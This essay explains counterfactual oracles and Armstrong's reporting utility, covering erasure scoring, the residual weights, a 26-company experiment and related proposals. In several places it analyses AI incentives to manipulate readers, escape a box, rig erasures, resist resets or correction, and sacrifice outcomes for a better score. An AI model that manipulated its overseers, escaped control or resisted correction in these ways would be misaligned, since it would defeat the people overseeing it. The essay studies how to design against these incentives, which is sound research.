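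The same reasoning applies to messages far more dangerous than an inflated number. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that at least one of their oracle's possible outputs would get its users to release it, and that release would bring the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle would choose that output. Their alternative, a counterfactual oracle, answers questions about any measurable quantity and earns a reward only when its answer is erased and an automatic system then checks it. When the answer will be read, the oracle shuts down with zero reward before the users see it, so escaping gains it nothing. When the answer is erased, no user reads it, so it can't persuade anyone to release the oracle.

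*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) describes the design as a biased coin flip between two modes. In "read mode" the answer can change the world, but the reward is always 0. In "reward mode" the reward depends on the world, but nobody reads the answer. The oracle never has both the incentive and the ability to influence the world at the same time. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) represents the design with two copies of the world, one where people read the answer and one where they don't. The reward depends only on the unread copy, so the oracle has no reason to make self-fulfilling prophecies.

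### What the erasure has to be like

All of this depends on P(E) and E(u|E) staying the same whatever the agent prints. Suppose an equipment fault made erasure twice as likely for any number of 0.5 or more. An agent with a true expectation of 0.4 would score 0.16 by printing 0.4 and 0.15 by printing 0.5, but it would print 0.5 because that score would count twice as often.

The agent must have no other way to influence the erasure either. It gets nothing in the read case and, if it reports honestly, a positive expected score in the erased case, so it would cause erasures if it could. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call an event "unriggable" if, at every point in the agent's history, the event's probability doesn't depend on the agent's policy. They illustrate a riggable event with a robot whose job is to give wristbands to adults at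 the door of a concert venue and later serve drinks at the bar. It earns a reward for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband and a penalty for each drink it serves to someone without one. Humans check the IDs of only 1% of the people it lets in, so the robot gives everybody a wristband in order to sell more drinks.

The erasure must also be independent of u. If thunderstorms sometimes cut the power and wiped the message, and the same storms damaged the crop, the agent would print its expectation for stormy days. It might expect 0.9 in general but only 0.6 in a storm, and it would print 0.6 every day. This answer would be honest, but the operators would misunderstand it. Using a random number generator that affects nothing else to trigger the erasure avoids the problem.

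The agent must also be unable to predict the erasure. If a flaw in the generator let it work out that people would read today's message, every number it could report would be worth zero to it, and it would have no reason to prefer the true one. It would have a reason to be honest only on days when the message was erased and nobody could read it.

Armstrong requires the box, including the agent's internal workings, to be set up so that people cannot figure out what an erased message was. If the operators could recover the number from a log, it could influence them, and E(u|E) would again depend on q. They must also avoid asking a second oracle the same question, because its answer could reintroduce the influence that the erasure removed.

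Finally, the outcome has to be measurable without anyone seeing the prediction. Nobody needs to calculate the score for an agent that cares directly about the crop and the message, but a trained oracle needs an automatic system that stores its answer, waits for the outcome and works out the reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore restrict the oracle to questions that people can specify completely, with a source of data chosen in advance. If doctors ask whether a treatment will work, they will get a useful answer only if they actually test the treatment after an erasure. A drawback is that they have to run the test without the oracle's advice, perhaps on a treatment that it would have told them to avoid.

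### Ignoring the read case without disbelieving it

The agent knows that people will probably read its message. If the operators asked it for the probability of erasure and scored the answer properly, it would say one in a hundred. But its payoff gives no weight to the ninety-nine cases in which the message is read, so it chooses its number as if those cases could not happen.

Armstrong had worked out the underlying argument earlier, under the name "false thermodynamic miracle". Suppose an agent's utility is a constant C if an event X does not happen and an ordinary utility u if it does, and suppose the agent cannot affect X. Its expected utility is

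P(not X) × C + P(X) × E(u|X).

The first term and the factor P(X) are the same for every action, so maximising the whole expression is the same as maximising E(u|X). The sizes of C and P(X) don't matter, provided P(X) is above zero. In Armstrong's original case, an "ON" signal passes through a channel, and X is the extremely unlikely event that random noise overwrites it. In the erasure design, X is the erasure and C is 0.

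Armstrong and O'Rourke call this "effective disbelief" in their paper on indifference methods and explain it with a bet. Someone who is certain that a coin will land tails will bet on tails at any odds. So will someone who is unsure how it will land but gets a fixed reward whenever it lands heads, because losing the bet doesn't change that reward. To make this precise, they consider an agent that rules out an event by discarding every history containing it and rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to one. If the event is unriggable, the rescaling divides the value of every policy by the same number, so this agent ranks its policies the same way as an agent whose reward is fixed whenever the event happens.

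This argument relies heavily on the agent being unable to affect X. One commenter imagined an AI that cared only about worlds in which John F. Kennedy was never assassinated. If it saw even a tiny chance of influencing whether the assassination happened, it might be extremely keen to try.

Another commenter objected that the method plants a false belief in the agent, which can't give reliable control. An agent that thinks nobody will read its message may look for other ways the message could matter. It might infer that the users can see the message through a back channel, or that they are really consulting an identical copy of the agent. Armstrong replied that the agent has no false beliefs. It knows that people read its message in most worlds, but it doesn't care about those worlds.

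A third participant objected that if the agent behaves exactly as it would with the false belief, it should also behave as if it had drawn the conclusions that belief leads to. Armstrong answered with the example of a coin. If designers give an agent a prior probability of 2/3 for heads, its estimate will move towards 1/2 as it studies the coin and the physics of the toss. If they instead leave its beliefs alone and double its reward when the coin lands heads, it will act as if the probability were 2/3 however much it learns.

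The two of them largely agreed in the end. Before the agent has any evidence that its message got out, cases where the message is erased but people somehow see it anyway are too improbable to affect its choice. But if it observes people reacting to its message, those are the only cases left that it cares about, and it will act as if it were in one of them. Armstrong proposed turning the oracle off before that point. His reply answers the objection about false belief, but the agent's good behaviour still depends on shutting it down early enough.

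### An experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small counterfactual oracle to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, numbered 1 to 26. If nobody sees the prediction, company i makes a profit of 26 − i. If people do see it, investors and consumers react, and the profit is 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction. The oracle was a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. Its input identified the company, and it learned only from episodes in which its prediction was erased.

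Its squared error in the erased cases fell to zero. In the read cases the error did not, because the network was predicting what the profit would have been if nobody had seen the answer. The formulas for profit give these figures for a fully trained oracle:

| Unread profit, which is also the oracle's answer | Profit once people read the answer | Self-consistent prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.75 |
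| 6 | 7.8 | 10.5 |
| 13 | 16.9 | 22.75 |
| 25 | 32.5 | 43.75 |

For the company with an unread profit of 6, the self-consistent prediction p solves p = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6p, which gives p = 10.5. For every company, the self-consistent prediction is 1.75 times the unread profit, while the profit after people read the oracle's answer is 1.3 times the unread profit. If users ask about all 26 companies equally often, the mean squared error in the read cases should level off at about 19.

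The choice of score would matter much more without the erasures. For a company with an unread profit of N, an oracle that maximised the quadratic score on read predictions would have an expected score of 1.4Nq + 0.2q² from predicting q. This rises with q without limit, so the oracle would always predict the largest profit the format allowed. With negative squared error, it would predict the self-consistent 1.75N. When the payoff counts only erased cases, the oracle predicts N under either score.

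The experiment shows which number the training produces. It is weak evidence about manipulation, because a network that learns 26 fixed values cannot plan to influence anyone, with or without erasures.

### Which world the answer describes

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, argues that the erased case is the wrong one to ask about. Reading the answer makes the assumption that nobody would read it false, and the person asking knew this beforehand. If the outcome depends on what the reader comes to believe, the answer describes a different situation from the reader's own. For example, an investor who wants to know what company 20 will actually earn needs the figure 7.8, but the oracle prints 6, the figure for the erased case.

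A commenter on Armstrong's proposal had raised a sharper version of this worry. If businesses normally rely on an oracle, they suddenly lose a trusted source of guidance when its answer is erased, and the oracle's forecast will include the resulting confusion. Its predictions would become less accurate in proportion to how useful they had been. The problem should be small if an erasure removes one answer among many, but serious if everyone is waiting for that answer.

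Heitzig would have the oracle report a range of values that still holds after people have read it. His general construction applies to sets of any shape, but the result is simple when the oracle reports an interval and two conditions hold. First, the outcome must vary continuously with a single announced number and never fall as that number rises. Second, announcing a range must never produce an outcome that no single number in it would produce. The range then runs from the outcome when the oracle gives no answer to the self-consistent value reached by starting there and repeatedly using each result as the next prediction. For the boxed greenhouse, the range is 0.3 to 0.375, and the erasure design reports the lower end.

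Unlike a self-consistent prediction, the erased answer always exists and is always unique. No report is self-consistent in the greenhouse with the 0.7 rule, but if operators who receive no number leave the agent running, an agent that cares only about the erased score reports 0.9. The operators then read 0.9 and shut it down, so the harvest is poor. The report was still correct about what would have happened if they had received no number, and they needed that information to notice that something was odd. In the bank-run example, an agent could choose among three self-consistent probabilities, but a run has only one probability when the newspaper prints no prediction.

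How useful that number is depends on how operators respond when the message is erased. If they shut the greenhouse down whenever a message failed to arrive, the agent would honestly report 0.2, and they would learn very little about its plans. Operators need to decide in advance how they will respond to an erasure, and choose a response that creates the situation they want to know about.

### Conditions, probabilities and several questions at once

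Armstrong extended the boxed design to questions about what would happen under particular conditions. Suppose that after the agent has written its number, the operators flip two coins that it cannot influence, and turn up the heating only if both land heads. Let Y be this event, with probability 0.25, and suppose the expected utility given Y is 0.8.

If the agent's payoff is I_E × (2q·u·I_Y − q²), its best report is the expectation of u × I_Y, which is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. If the operators put 1 in place of u, its best report is the probability of Y, 0.25. They can divide the first answer by the second to get 0.8. Alternatively, they can move the second indicator outside the brackets:

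I_E × I_Y × (2qu − q²).

The score now counts only when the erasure and Y both happen, so the agent prints 0.8 directly. But these cases are rarer. If erasures happen one time in a hundred, the score counts one time in four hundred. If Y were one particular string of 16 random bits, the score would count about once in 6.5 million rounds. Armstrong regarded such low probabilities as one of the main problems with the approach.

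This extension also helps when the agent forecasts both what happens if it is left running and what happens if it is shut down, since it could misstate either forecast to steer its readers. If the operators flip a coin to decide in every erased case, each forecast can sometimes be checked against an outcome, and the agent gains nothing by steering readers in the cases that don't count.

Armstrong also let the agent choose which condition to report on. In its message, the agent names a random string y as well as a number q, and the payoff is I_E × (2q·u·I_y − q²), where I_y is 1 if y comes up and 0 otherwise. For a given y, the agent's best payoff is proportional to the square of the expectation of u × I_y, so it picks the y for which that expectation is highest. This isn't always the best condition. If one heating setting has a probability of 0.25 and an expected utility of 0.8, and another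 has a probability of 0.75 and an expected utility of 0.4, the products are 0.2 and 0.3, so the agent names the second setting even though the crop does worse under it. The ranking is correct when all the strings are equally likely, but Armstrong noted that this assumption has its own problems.

Negative squared error would not work for this purpose, because the expected score of an honest report would be minus the variance of u × I_y. The agent would then look for the most predictable condition, such as a string that almost never comes up. Armstrong and O'Rourke use a similar method to find the most likely value of a variable, and they require a score whose best expected value rises with the probability reported. They also let an oracle answer several questions in one round by adding up the scores and multiplying the total by I_E.

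### Prediction and training without a utility function

Christiano asked whether the design needed a utility function or whether a simple sequence predictor would do, and Armstrong concluded that a sequence predictor was enough. In his version, a boxed system receives a series of observations and predicts the next one. Each erasure adds a special symbol to the system's history. The system always predicts as if that symbol had just appeared, even when people will read the prediction.

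Operators can also ask the same system for its prediction without the symbol and compare the two answers. The gap indicates how much the prediction depends on people reading it, and so how much room there is for manipulation. For the boxed greenhouse, the answers would be 0.3 with the symbol and 0.375 without it, assuming the system finds the only self-consistent number.

This brings the design close to ordinary machine learning. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes erasure as selecting an episode for training. On those episodes, an automatic system compares the hidden output with a label that the output could not have influenced. *problems with counterfactual oracles* also separates "training" episodes from "use" episodes, in which people read the output but the oracle doesn't learn.

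A standard supervised system learns from a fixed set of labelled examples before it is put into use. Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* points out that conditions change over time and that the training data may contain accidental correlations that don't hold elsewhere. He proposes to keep labelling a random subset of cases while the system is in use, choosing each case only after the system has produced its output. If the system cannot predict which cases will be chosen, it cannot behave differently on them, so its performance on the labelled cases is evidence of how it performs on the rest.

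The evidence is statistical, however, and labels accumulate slowly. If one answer in a hundred is erased, 100,000 questions produce about 1,000 labels, and a type of bad answer that occurs once in 10,000 questions would probably receive none. More frequent erasures would speed up learning but destroy more answers that people wanted to read.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids losing answers by having erasures happen only in the "planning world", the model that the agent uses to choose its output. In reality, people read every answer. The drawback seems to be that there are no real erasures against which to check the model's predictions of what happens when nobody reads an answer.

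*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more radical separation between predictions and their effects. Its predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and the consequences of its published answers never serve as a reward in training. Bengio and colleagues hope that such a predictor will be very unlikely to develop preferences about the world in the first place. Armstrong's agent does have preferences, and the erasure confines them to cases in which its message can have no effect. Bengio and colleagues also want their predictor to forecast the effects of its own published answers, which Armstrong's design deliberately leaves out.

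## The version for an agent that also acts

The payoff I_E × (2qu − q²) suits a boxed agent, whose work ends once it has sent its message. An agent that runs the greenhouse all season needs a further incentive, because if people read its message, this payoff is zero whatever happens to the crop, and the agent has no reason to keep watering the plants. Operators could switch off a boxed agent at that point and lose nothing, but they still need this one to tend the greenhouse.

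In *AI printing the utility value it’s maximising*, Armstrong lets the agent act freely in the world and gives it a box through which it can send one message. He then keeps a small part of the agent's original aim for the case where people read that message.

### The reporting utility

The message contains a single number q, and a random process erases it one time in a thousand. The agent has to print an honest q and also pursue u, so Armstrong gives it a modified utility function, the reporting utility u#. The following reconstruction fits his description of the terms and their sizes:

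u# = I_E × (2qu − q²) + w × (1 − I_E) × u.

The expression in the first brackets is the quadratic score, which also appears in Armstrong's follow-up post, *a most peculiar utility function*. This score counts only in the erased case. In the read case, the agent gets u multiplied by a residual weight w of one in a million. Counting this residual term in the erased case too would barely change the agent's behavior, because it would add only a millionth of u to a much larger score.

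Before it sends the message, the agent's expected payoff is

P(E) × (2q·E(u|E) − q²) + w × (1 − P(E)) × E(u|not E).

Suppose a cold spring has left the greenhouse agent with an expected utility of 0.6 in the erased case. If it reports this honestly, the erased case contributes 0.001 × 0.36 = 0.00036 to its expected payoff. The read case can contribute at most 0.000001, with a perfect crop. The agent therefore plans almost entirely for the erased case, which it considers very unlikely.

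If the agent reports honestly, the erased case contributes P(E) × E(u|E)². This term grows with E(u|E), so the agent looks for a plan that makes E(u|E) high and then reports the value it expects to reach. But the squaring also gives it a stronger incentive to gather information than a plain u-maximiser has.

### How accurate the report is

The residual term gives the agent a small reason to misreport, because in the read case its number can change what people do. Write R(q) for the expected utility in the read case after a report of q, and R'(q) for its slope. If R is smooth, the best report satisfies

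2P(E) × (E(u|E) − q) + w × (1 − P(E)) × R'(q) = 0.

With Armstrong's numbers, the report is off by about 0.0005 × R'(q). In the boxed greenhouse, the operators' reaction had a slope of 0.2, and the agent overstated its expected utility by 0.1 when they scored every message. With a residual weight of one in a million, a reaction with the same slope shifts the report by only 0.0001.

Armstrong's conclusion that the report must lie within about 1/1000 of the true value, E(u|E), holds if the slope of R never exceeds 2, but the design does not guarantee this. He relies on the bounds of u to limit the effect of the residual term, and those bounds limit how high R can go but not how steeply it can rise.

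Suppose the agent's true value is 0.60, and the operators will send spare staff to the greenhouse only if it reports at least 0.62. In the read case, the extra help would raise u from 0.2 to 1. If the agent prints 0.62, the penalty for inaccuracy is 0.001 × 0.02², or 4 in ten million. The gain from the help is about 0.000001 × 0.8, or 8 in ten million. The agent therefore prints 0.62, and its error is twenty times the stated limit.

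We can limit the error without assuming anything about slopes by comparing the agent's largest possible gain with its loss. Since u lies between 0 and 1, the agent can gain at most w × (1 − P(E)) from any reaction. It loses P(E) × d² from an error of size d, so the error can be at most √(w × (1 − P(E)) / P(E)), which is about 0.03 with Armstrong's numbers.

This weaker guarantee is still useful. Under the rule that shuts down any agent reporting more than 0.7, the original greenhouse agent had a true value of 0.9 and printed 0.7. With the reporting utility, that lie would lose it 0.00004 in expected utility and gain it only 0.0000007, so it prints 0.9 and accepts the shutdown. It would still stop people from reading the number if it could do so at little loss of utility. An agent whose true value is between 0.7 and about 0.723 still prints 0.7. Operators who act on a sharp threshold should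 therefore expect reports to bunch on the side the agent prefers.

The operators can also remove most of the remaining error by choosing the minimum report that earns extra staff at random between 0.4 and 0.8, after the agent has written its number. The average utility in the read case then rises steadily from 0.2 to 1 over that range, with a slope of 2, and the agent's error is 0.001, as Armstrong claimed.

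### After the message

Once the agent has printed q, the q² in the score is constant, so it no longer affects the agent's choices. If the agent learns that the process erased the message, it maximises 2q × u, and if it learns that people read the message, it maximises w × u. Each is a multiple of u, so in either case it behaves like an ordinary u-maximiser. *a most peculiar utility function* calls this smooth change of aim a peculiar form of corrigibility, which means accepting correction or a change of goals without resistance.

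While the agent is unsure which case it is in, it has to weigh both. After a report of 0.6, a unit of u in the erased case counts for 0.001 × 1.2 = 0.0012, and a unit in the read case counts for just under 0.000001. The agent therefore favours the erased case by about 1,200 to 1. Armstrong rounds this to a thousand to one, since the read case is about a thousand times more likely but has a weight of only one in a million. The exact ratio is proportional to q, so it is about 1,800 to 1 after a report of 0.9 and 200 to 1 after a report of 0.1.

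The agent's beliefs remain accurate throughout. It thinks there is a 99.9% chance that people read its message. Suppose it then sees a work order to move half the plants to another building, which is 100 times as likely if the operators have read the number. The agent is now 99.999% sure that they have, but when it acts, it still gives the erased case 12 times as much weight as the read case. It may therefore go on heating space for plants that are about to leave. If an operator then quotes the number 0.60 back to it, and this is another 100,000 times as likely in the read case, the weights shift to more than 8,000 to 1 in favour of the read case, and the agent begins to tend the greenhouse it actually has.

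The residual term is there to stop the agent from acting only for far-fetched cases. If w were zero, no amount of evidence could reverse the weights, and the agent would act only for cases in which the process had erased the message after all, as a boxed oracle would if left running after people react to its message. For example, the operators might have thought of the same number by coincidence, or the cameras might be faulty. The agent would prepare for whatever is most likely in those cases, which may have little to do with the real greenhouse.

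Armstrong thinks careful observation can probably overcome odds of a thousand to one. If it can't, he thinks that is even better, because the agent then can't easily tell whether people know q. This seems too optimistic, because an agent that can't tell whether people know q also can't adjust to changes the operators have made quietly. If they have reduced the water supply after reading the report and the agent sees only weak signs of this, it will keep to a plan that assumes a full supply.

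### Trading one case against the other

The weights also affect plans that the agent makes before it sends the message. At a true value of 0.6, the agent would give up one unit of u in the read case for about 0.0008 of a unit in the erased case. A plain u-maximiser weights the cases by their probabilities alone, so it would demand 999 units in the erased case for the same sacrifice, about 1.2 million times as much.

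In many decisions this makes no difference, because the same plan is best in both cases. Clean vents help the crop whether or not anyone reads a message. Problems arise when an action has different effects in the two cases. Suppose operators always top up the water tank when they receive a number and otherwise leave it alone. If the agent fills the tank in advance, its expected utility in the erased case rises from 0.600 to 0.601, but in the read case the tank overflows and u falls from 0.9 to 0.1. The agent weighs the gain at about 12 in ten million and the loss at about 8 in ten million, so it fills the tank and ruins the crop in 999 seasons out of 1,000.

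A commenter on Armstrong's thermodynamic-miracle proposal objected to trades of this kind. The commenter argued that an AI that cares only about an improbable event would sacrifice anything in the probable world to do slightly better in the improbable one, and would presumably try to escape if it were boxed. Another participant replied that, by Armstrong's derivation, such an AI would be no more eager to escape than the original AI would be if the event had happened. The commenter accepted the derivation but still worried that an AI might notice imperfections in its simulated environment and try to get out.

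That reply concerns testing what an AI would do under a false belief, in a setting where its actions do no damage. It is much less reassuring when the agent is running a real greenhouse, because the operators almost always end up in the read case, and the agent's plans for the erased case can spoil it. The residual term limits the sacrifice, since the agent will no longer give up "anything" for an arbitrarily small gain. But with u bounded between 0 and 1, the agent can still give up everything in the read case for a gain of 0.001 in the erased case.

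Operators can reduce the opportunities for such trades. They could follow the same routine whether or not a number arrives, except for any response to the number itself. They could also ask for the report as soon as they start the agent, which would leave it little time to make preparations that help in one case and hurt in the other. These precautions would not help with an agent that found a trade the operators had overlooked.

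*Utility indifference*, a later article on designing a reliable off-switch, describes a stranger kind of trade. It considers an agent that gives one utility function a fixed weight of 75% in worlds where nobody presses a button, and another a fixed 25% in worlds where somebody does, whatever the real probabilities. The agent could buy a lottery ticket and commit itself to pressing the button if the ticket loses. If nobody presses the button, the ticket must have won, so the agent acts as if the ticket had a 75% chance of winning.

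The reporting utility uses the real probabilities of erasure and reading, so it doesn't have this exact fault. But a similar trick would work if the agent could influence *when* erasures happen, even without changing how often they do. It could make them happen only in seasons with a full crop. E(u|E) would then be 1, and the agent would print 1 and get the highest possible score without improving any harvest.

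Like the boxed agent, the acting agent would cause erasures if it could. At a true value of 0.6, an erasure is worth 0.36 to it, while a perfect crop in the read case is worth a millionth. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) proposed removing such preferences by adding a correction to the agent's utility that makes both results of a chance event equally valuable to it on average. Its example was an agent that would not bother to disable explosives meant to destroy it, because it would value being blown up as much as defecting successfully. The reporting utility has no such correction and relies entirely on the agent having no control over the erasure.

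This is harder to arrange for an agent that can move around and operate equipment than for one in a box. In the same report, Armstrong recommended using something like a quantum measurement as the chance event, so that its probability stays constant as the agent learns more. A boxed agent that could predict a reading would be indifferent among the numbers it could print, but an agent that also acts would still have the residual term, so it would print whichever number had the best effect on its readers.

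### Choosing the residual weight

A smaller w makes the report more accurate but leaves the agent more willing to act on improbable hypotheses after the message. *AI printing the utility value it’s maximising* points out this tradeoff, and the reconstructed formula shows how severe it is. The figures below assume an erasure probability of 1/1000 and, for the last column, a report of 0.6.

| Residual weight w | Error when R has a slope of 1 | Largest possible error | Weight on the erased case against the read case |
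|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 12 to 1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.005 | 0.10 | 120 to 1 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.0005 | 0.03 | 1,200 to 1 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.000005 | 0.003 | 120,000 to 1 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.0000005 | 0.001 | 1.2 million to 1 |

To guarantee an accuracy of 1/1000 against every possible reaction, the operators would need a residual weight of about one in a billion. The agent would then give the read case equal weight only after seeing evidence more than a million times as likely in that case as in the other.

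Erasing messages more often doesn't ease the tension. The square of the largest possible error, times the weight on the erased case relative to the read case, equals 2q whatever w and P(E) the operators choose, so halving the error quadruples the weight. If the operators erase one message in ten instead of one in a thousand and keep the same accuracy, the agent behaves the same way afterwards, but they lose a hundred times as many messages.

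The design does tolerate mistakes about P(E), because the agent's target, E(u|E), doesn't depend on how often erasures happen. If the operators believe the probability is 1/1000 and it is really 1/4000, the largest possible error doubles to about 0.06, and the agent favours the erased case by 300 to 1 instead of 1,200 to 1. If it is really 1/250, the largest possible error halves and the ratio quadruples. The accuracy guarantee disappears only if erasures are about as rare as w, which is one in a million.

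Armstrong also considers imperfect erasure. If one erased message in a thousand leaks and people read it, the agent has a second small reason to influence its readers, because their reaction can change an outcome on which it receives the full score. For a true value of 0.6, the largest possible error rises from about 0.03 to about 0.05. Armstrong is right that the method degrades gradually at this leak rate, but it would be nearly useless if one erased message in ten leaked, because the error could then reach about 0.39.

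### Repeated reports

A gardener's employers would probably want an estimate every week. Armstrong doubts that the method extends to a long series of reports, say a thousand or more, because some of the weights would become so extreme that the agent might start to consider "miraculous" hypotheses.

The difficulty already appears with two reports. Suppose each report has its own one-in-a-thousand chance of being erased, and the operators add the two scores. When only the second message is erased, people have still read the first. If a false first report would raise u from 0.2 to 1 in that case, the agent's expected payoff there would rise from 0.001 × 0.04 to 0.001 × 1, a gain of 0.00096. An error of d in the first report reduces the expected payoff by only 0.001 × d², so the agent would accept an error of up to 0.98.

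To keep the first report honest, the operators have to give very little weight to everything that happens after people read the first message, including the score on the second. They could do this by replacing the plain u in the residual term with a second complete reporting utility. The second score would then have a weight of one in a million, and the case in which people read both messages would have a weight of one in a trillion. After ten reports, the case in which people had read every message would have a weight of one in 10^60, even though its probability would be 99%.

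Even the second report could be off by 0.03 unless the agent put the probability that the process had erased the first message below roughly one in a trillion. If the process had erased it, the agent would gain far more from influencing readers with its second number than it could lose through inaccuracy. The operators could tell the agent that they had read the first message, but no announcement is that reliable. The agent would have to consider that somebody might have forged the announcement or that its own sensors might have failed, which are the sort of hypotheses that worried Armstrong.

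A single erasure covering every message would avoid the stacked weights, but it would work only if the agent sent all its numbers at once. If the reports came one after another, the agent would see people react to the first number, know that they were going to read the later ones too, and choose those numbers for their effect.

Armstrong would prefer to reset the agent after each estimate, so that every report starts with fresh weights. This would require the agent to be fully corrigible. Once the agent knows people have read its last message, it maximises u in the world it sees around it. A reset would make it willing to sacrifice that world for a tiny gain in the case where its next message is erased, so its current aims give it a reason to prevent the reset.

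Getting an agent to accept a planned change of utility function, without trying to cause or prevent it, is a separate research problem. Armstrong and O'Rourke present methods for a "seamless transition", in which the agent acts beforehand as if it did not expect the change. *Utility indifference* describes the general problem as open. It reports an argument by Yudkowsky and Fallenstein against using Armstrong's original correction term for agents that make a sequence of decisions. Either the agent disapproves of the corrections its future self will calculate, or it counts on a larger correction to make up for any harm it does to its prospects after the change. In the second case, it behaves as if only its old utility function mattered, and would delete the mechanism for changing that function if it could rewrite itself.

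## How the reporting term changes what the agent pursues

Erasure removes the agent's reason to influence its readers, but an agent that runs a greenhouse has other ways to raise its score. It can change the crop, or change what it knows about the crop before it reports. The quadratic score itself creates both incentives, so they are easiest to study without erasure. Suppose the agent's payoff is 2qu − q², it has to report q at a fixed time, and nobody else sees q.

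### The square of a later expectation

At the fixed time, the agent reports Q, its expectation of u at that moment. Afterwards it maximises a multiple of u, as in the full design. Before the report, it may not know what Q will be, because it may still learn something. But it knows that an honest report will give it Q² on average, so it chooses the plan with the highest average value of Q².

A designer can easily make an agent maximise the average of u² by squaring the utility of every outcome. But Armstrong had thought that no utility function could make an agent maximise the square of its own expectation of u, since a utility function ranks outcomes and doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs. The quadratic score makes this possible because the number the agent writes is part of the outcome.

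Armstrong illustrates the effect with three options, using a u that runs from 0 to 2:

- Option A guarantees that u is 1.
- Option B makes u equal to 2 with probability 49% and 0 otherwise, and the agent doesn't learn which before it reports.
- Option C makes u equal to 2 with probability 48% and 0 otherwise, and the agent does learn which before it reports.

Under A, the agent writes 1 and scores 1. Under B, it writes 0.98 and its average score is 0.98², or 0.9604. Under C, it writes 2 and scores 4 if the gamble succeeds, and writes 0 and scores 0 if the gamble fails, so its average score is 0.48 × 4 = 1.92.

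| Option | Average of u | Average of u² | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.98 | 1.96 | 0.9604 |
| C | 0.96 | 1.92 | 1.92 |

An agent that maximised u would choose A, and one that maximised u² would choose B. The agent with the quadratic score chooses C, even though C has the lowest expected u of the three, because it learns the result of C before reporting. If it learned the result only after reporting, it would report 0.96, and C would be worth 0.9216 to it, less than A or B.

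The average of Q² equals the square of the average of Q plus the variance of Q. For option C, these two terms are 0.9216 and 0.9984, which add up to 1.92. In A and B, the agent learns nothing before the report, so the variance is zero. Before it reports, the agent therefore pursues both a high expectation of u and an expectation that is likely to change.

### What the agent will pay for information

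An agent that maximises u alone wants information only if it might act on that information. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the greenhouse's seeds carry an incurable disease. Infected seeds yield nothing, healthy seeds yield a full crop, and no plan can change that. The agent's expected utility is 0.6, so its average score with the reporting term is 0.36. With a laboratory test, the agent would know in advance whether to report 1 or 0, and its average score would rise to 0.6.

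The test uses up seeds, so a healthy crop will be smaller. The agent still orders the test if a healthy crop would have a utility of at least 0.775, because 0.6 × 0.775² is about 0.6², or 0.36. At a utility of 0.775, the test lowers the season's expected utility from 0.6 to 0.465. A u-maximiser would not use any seeds on the test.

The agent can also create uncertainty where there was none. Suppose one planting plan guarantees a utility of 0.6, while an experimental variety gives a full crop with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise, and the agent will learn the outcome within a week. The agent plants the experimental variety, because its average score is 0.4 and the guaranteed plan's is 0.6² = 0.36. If u is between 0 and 1, the agent gives up at most 0.25 of expected utility this way. A plan with expected utility m scores at least m² on average, and no plan's average score exceeds its expected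 utility, so the agent never replaces that plan with one whose expected utility is below m². The difference between m and m² is largest at m = 0.5, where the agent would trade a certain half crop for a gamble with slightly more than a 25% chance of a full one.

These incentives end when the agent reports, so the reporting term gives it no reason to favor a gamble that resolves afterward. Asking for an early report therefore also helps here, though it gives the operators a less informed answer. The operators need to set the reporting time themselves, because an agent that could choose it would wait for the harvest and report the result.

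Kreps and Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, described people who distinguish between lotteries by when the uncertainty resolves. No single utility function over the payoffs can represent such choices. The reporting agent seems to choose this way if you observe only the crop, but it is still an ordinary expected-utility maximiser because its utility function covers both the crop and the number it reports.

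The comparison is closer for early news about income than for early news about consumption. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026), in *Time Consistency Temporal Resolution and Separation*, note that the Kreps–Porteus model builds in a "pure psychic preference" for learning early or late about one's consumption. They distinguish this from learning early about one's income, which helps with planning. The agent's interest in the seed test is like the interest in income news, because the test helps it choose a number well.

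In the economics of forecasting, a score that makes people gather information is usually good. McCarthy wanted his weatherman to carry out worthwhile experiments, and Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, point out that a proper score may still pay an analyst too little to justify costly research. In their example, an investor pays an analyst 100 × (1 − squared error) for a forecast of whether a project will succeed. An analyst who believes the probability is 0.75 expects 81.25 from an honest report, while a report of 0.5 pays 75 whatever happens. If a risk-neutral analyst starts at 0.5 and research would move her to 0.75 or 0.25 with equal probability, the research is worth 6.25 to her, or 100 times the variance of her later belief.

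In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) show that for a score built from a convex function f, the gain from information is the average of f(Q) after learning minus f at the original expectation. They find that when every payment has to lie between 0 and 1, the f that maximizes this gain is V-shaped, with its point at the original expectation. For the seed test, such a score would raise the gain from 0.24 to 0.4. Smoother scores can be best when the designer doesn't know exactly what the forecaster could learn. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) shows that the quadratic and logarithmic scores are each optimal in some settings.

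Operators of an acting agent benefit from a well-informed report, but they don't want the agent to sacrifice the crop to get it. A V-shaped f would not help them, because the agent can misreport along its straight stretches without penalty. An exact report requires a strictly convex f, and for any such f the average of f(Q) rises whenever the agent learns something that shifts its expectation. Any f that gives the agent an incentive to report exactly therefore also gives it an incentive to sacrifice some of the crop for information.

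### Predictable crops and dead ones

Negative squared error, −(q − u)², was as good as Armstrong's score for a boxed agent that cannot affect u, but it is much worse for an agent that can. Such an agent still prints Q, but its average score is minus the variance of u that remains when it reports, so making u higher does not in itself improve that average.

Under the greenhouse's best planting plan, the variance of u is 0.065, so the agent's average score is −0.065. If the agent lets every plant die, it can print 0 with certainty and score 0, so it kills the plants and honestly reports that it has done so.

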